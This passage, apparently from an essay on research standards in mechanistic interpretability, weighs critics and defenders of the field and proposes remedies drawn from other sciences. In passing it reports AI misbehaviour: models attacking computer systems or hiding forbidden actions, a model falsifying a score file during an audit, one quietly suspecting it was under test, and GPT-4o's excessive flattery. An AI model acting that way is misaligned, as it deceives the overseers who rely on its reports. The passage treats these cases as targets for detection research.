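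Labs can also argue that exploratory research is meant to produce hypotheses, and that publishing early lets other people start testing them. Early publication worked fairly well for the Jacobian lens. Anthropic released code, a demonstration on open models, and commentary from outside experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the lens's averages. Their improved version, which also builds on another variant called the R-lens, more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They explicitly ask readers to treat such updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

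Peer review might have led to a better title, but it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Both conflicting explanations of the card-shuffling networks had passed peer review.

These are good reasons for labs to publish early and on their own sites. They don't justify using "form" or "uses" where the evidence supports only "suggests", and choosing a weaker verb would not delay publication.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott against Potts

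Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that careful wording wouldn't help much because the research programme itself is misguided.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument is that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone can turn terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. If a short explanation did capture everything, they say, the model could probably have been much smaller. An explanation that leaves things out will tend to miss rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

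They also point to the field's record:

- Pictures meant to show what a neuron in an image classifier detects were often too strange to interpret.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset.
- Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in its 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the explanation got worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
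- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Hendrycks and his coauthor call the returns on mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommend representation engineering instead, which studies patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on that approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives.

The record they describe is real, but they sometimes simplify it. For example, they say that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's layers, but Adebayo and colleagues found this only for some kinds of map.

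Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered this kind of scepticism, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a document for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. He also lists practical benefits. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier to build a better one, and work on induction circuits later helped researchers design new kinds of language model.

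His answer is more convincing for interpretability in general than for the mechanistic kind. He counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, so some of his examples don't show that detailed circuits are useful. Being able to inspect every weight also doesn't show that the correct explanation will be short, which is the main point of Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument.

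The two sides were closer on safety than their conclusions suggest. Potts said he had no success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to identify a circuit to find the cause or fix it. If Potts had to assess a model's risks himself, he would rely mainly on behavioural testing in the near term while investing seriously in interpretability for the long term. Hendrycks and Hiscott would assume that the mechanistic approach will fail and plan accordingly. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how well the field's poor record so far predicts its future.

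Since then, labs have moved towards the critics on one point. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months and also studies models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reason is nearly the opposite of the critics', though, because Lindsey argues that safety work needs interpretability more than before. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and the team now helps investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

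Anthropic also has two possible examples of the success story that Potts found missing. In the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model falsified a score file. But the falsified file was already evidence of misbehaviour, so the lens mainly added a clue about intent. The second example is stronger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the same model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, which its output alone would not have revealed. So far, both accounts come from Anthropic, which built the model.

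### Proposed remedies and their precedents

Several proposals would make it easier to compare claims with tests, and most of them borrow from fields that had similar problems.

One proposal, from Lin and Liu, is that researchers disclose their assumptions, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. Researchers would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. In the paper, they would list their assumptions, give a test or possible finding that would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that patching doesn't activate other pathways. Lin and Liu recommend adding these requirements to conference checklists. They accept that researchers might respond with boilerplate,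 so reviewers would have to look for assumptions that could fail.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results, would address the problem of selected examples. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required a basic form of it by refusing to publish clinical trials that weren't registered before patients enrolled. For the workspace paper, Anthropic could have published several hundred prompts in advance, with the answer it expected after each swap. Interpretability researchers have no such requirement, but *Frontier Lag* (2026) shows that preregistration is practical in a neighbouring field. It is a preregistered audit of how academic papers report what AI systems can do, and its thresholds stay fixed across updates.

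A third proposal is to keep reviewing papers after publication. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and corrections too small for their own paper. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and warn readers following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Much of this discussion already happens in forums and chat servers, where it is easy to lose.

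One difficulty is getting people to contribute. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios that would give reviewers credit, but they haven't yet recruited users. They also expect some researchers to object that standards would restrict creative work. In response, they propose keeping the guidelines minimal and open to revision, and not treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

In biology, the MIAME standard, published in 2001, lists the minimum information researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Leading journals soon made it a condition of publication. An equivalent for interpretability might require researchers to report the model version, the layer, the prompts, the steering strengths and the number of features they searched. Chaudhury has proposed a disclosure standard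 for AI developers' claims in general, to address the gaps the audit found.

Reporting standards make a study easier to check but don't help readers decide how much to believe it. For that, medicine uses GRADE, a system adopted by the World Health Organization, among others, that rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too little data. An interpretability version could give interventions a higher starting rating than probes, then lower it if the researchers had tested only one network or picked the prompts themselves. Lan and colleagues cite both MIAME and GRADE as precedents, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on an equivalent of either.
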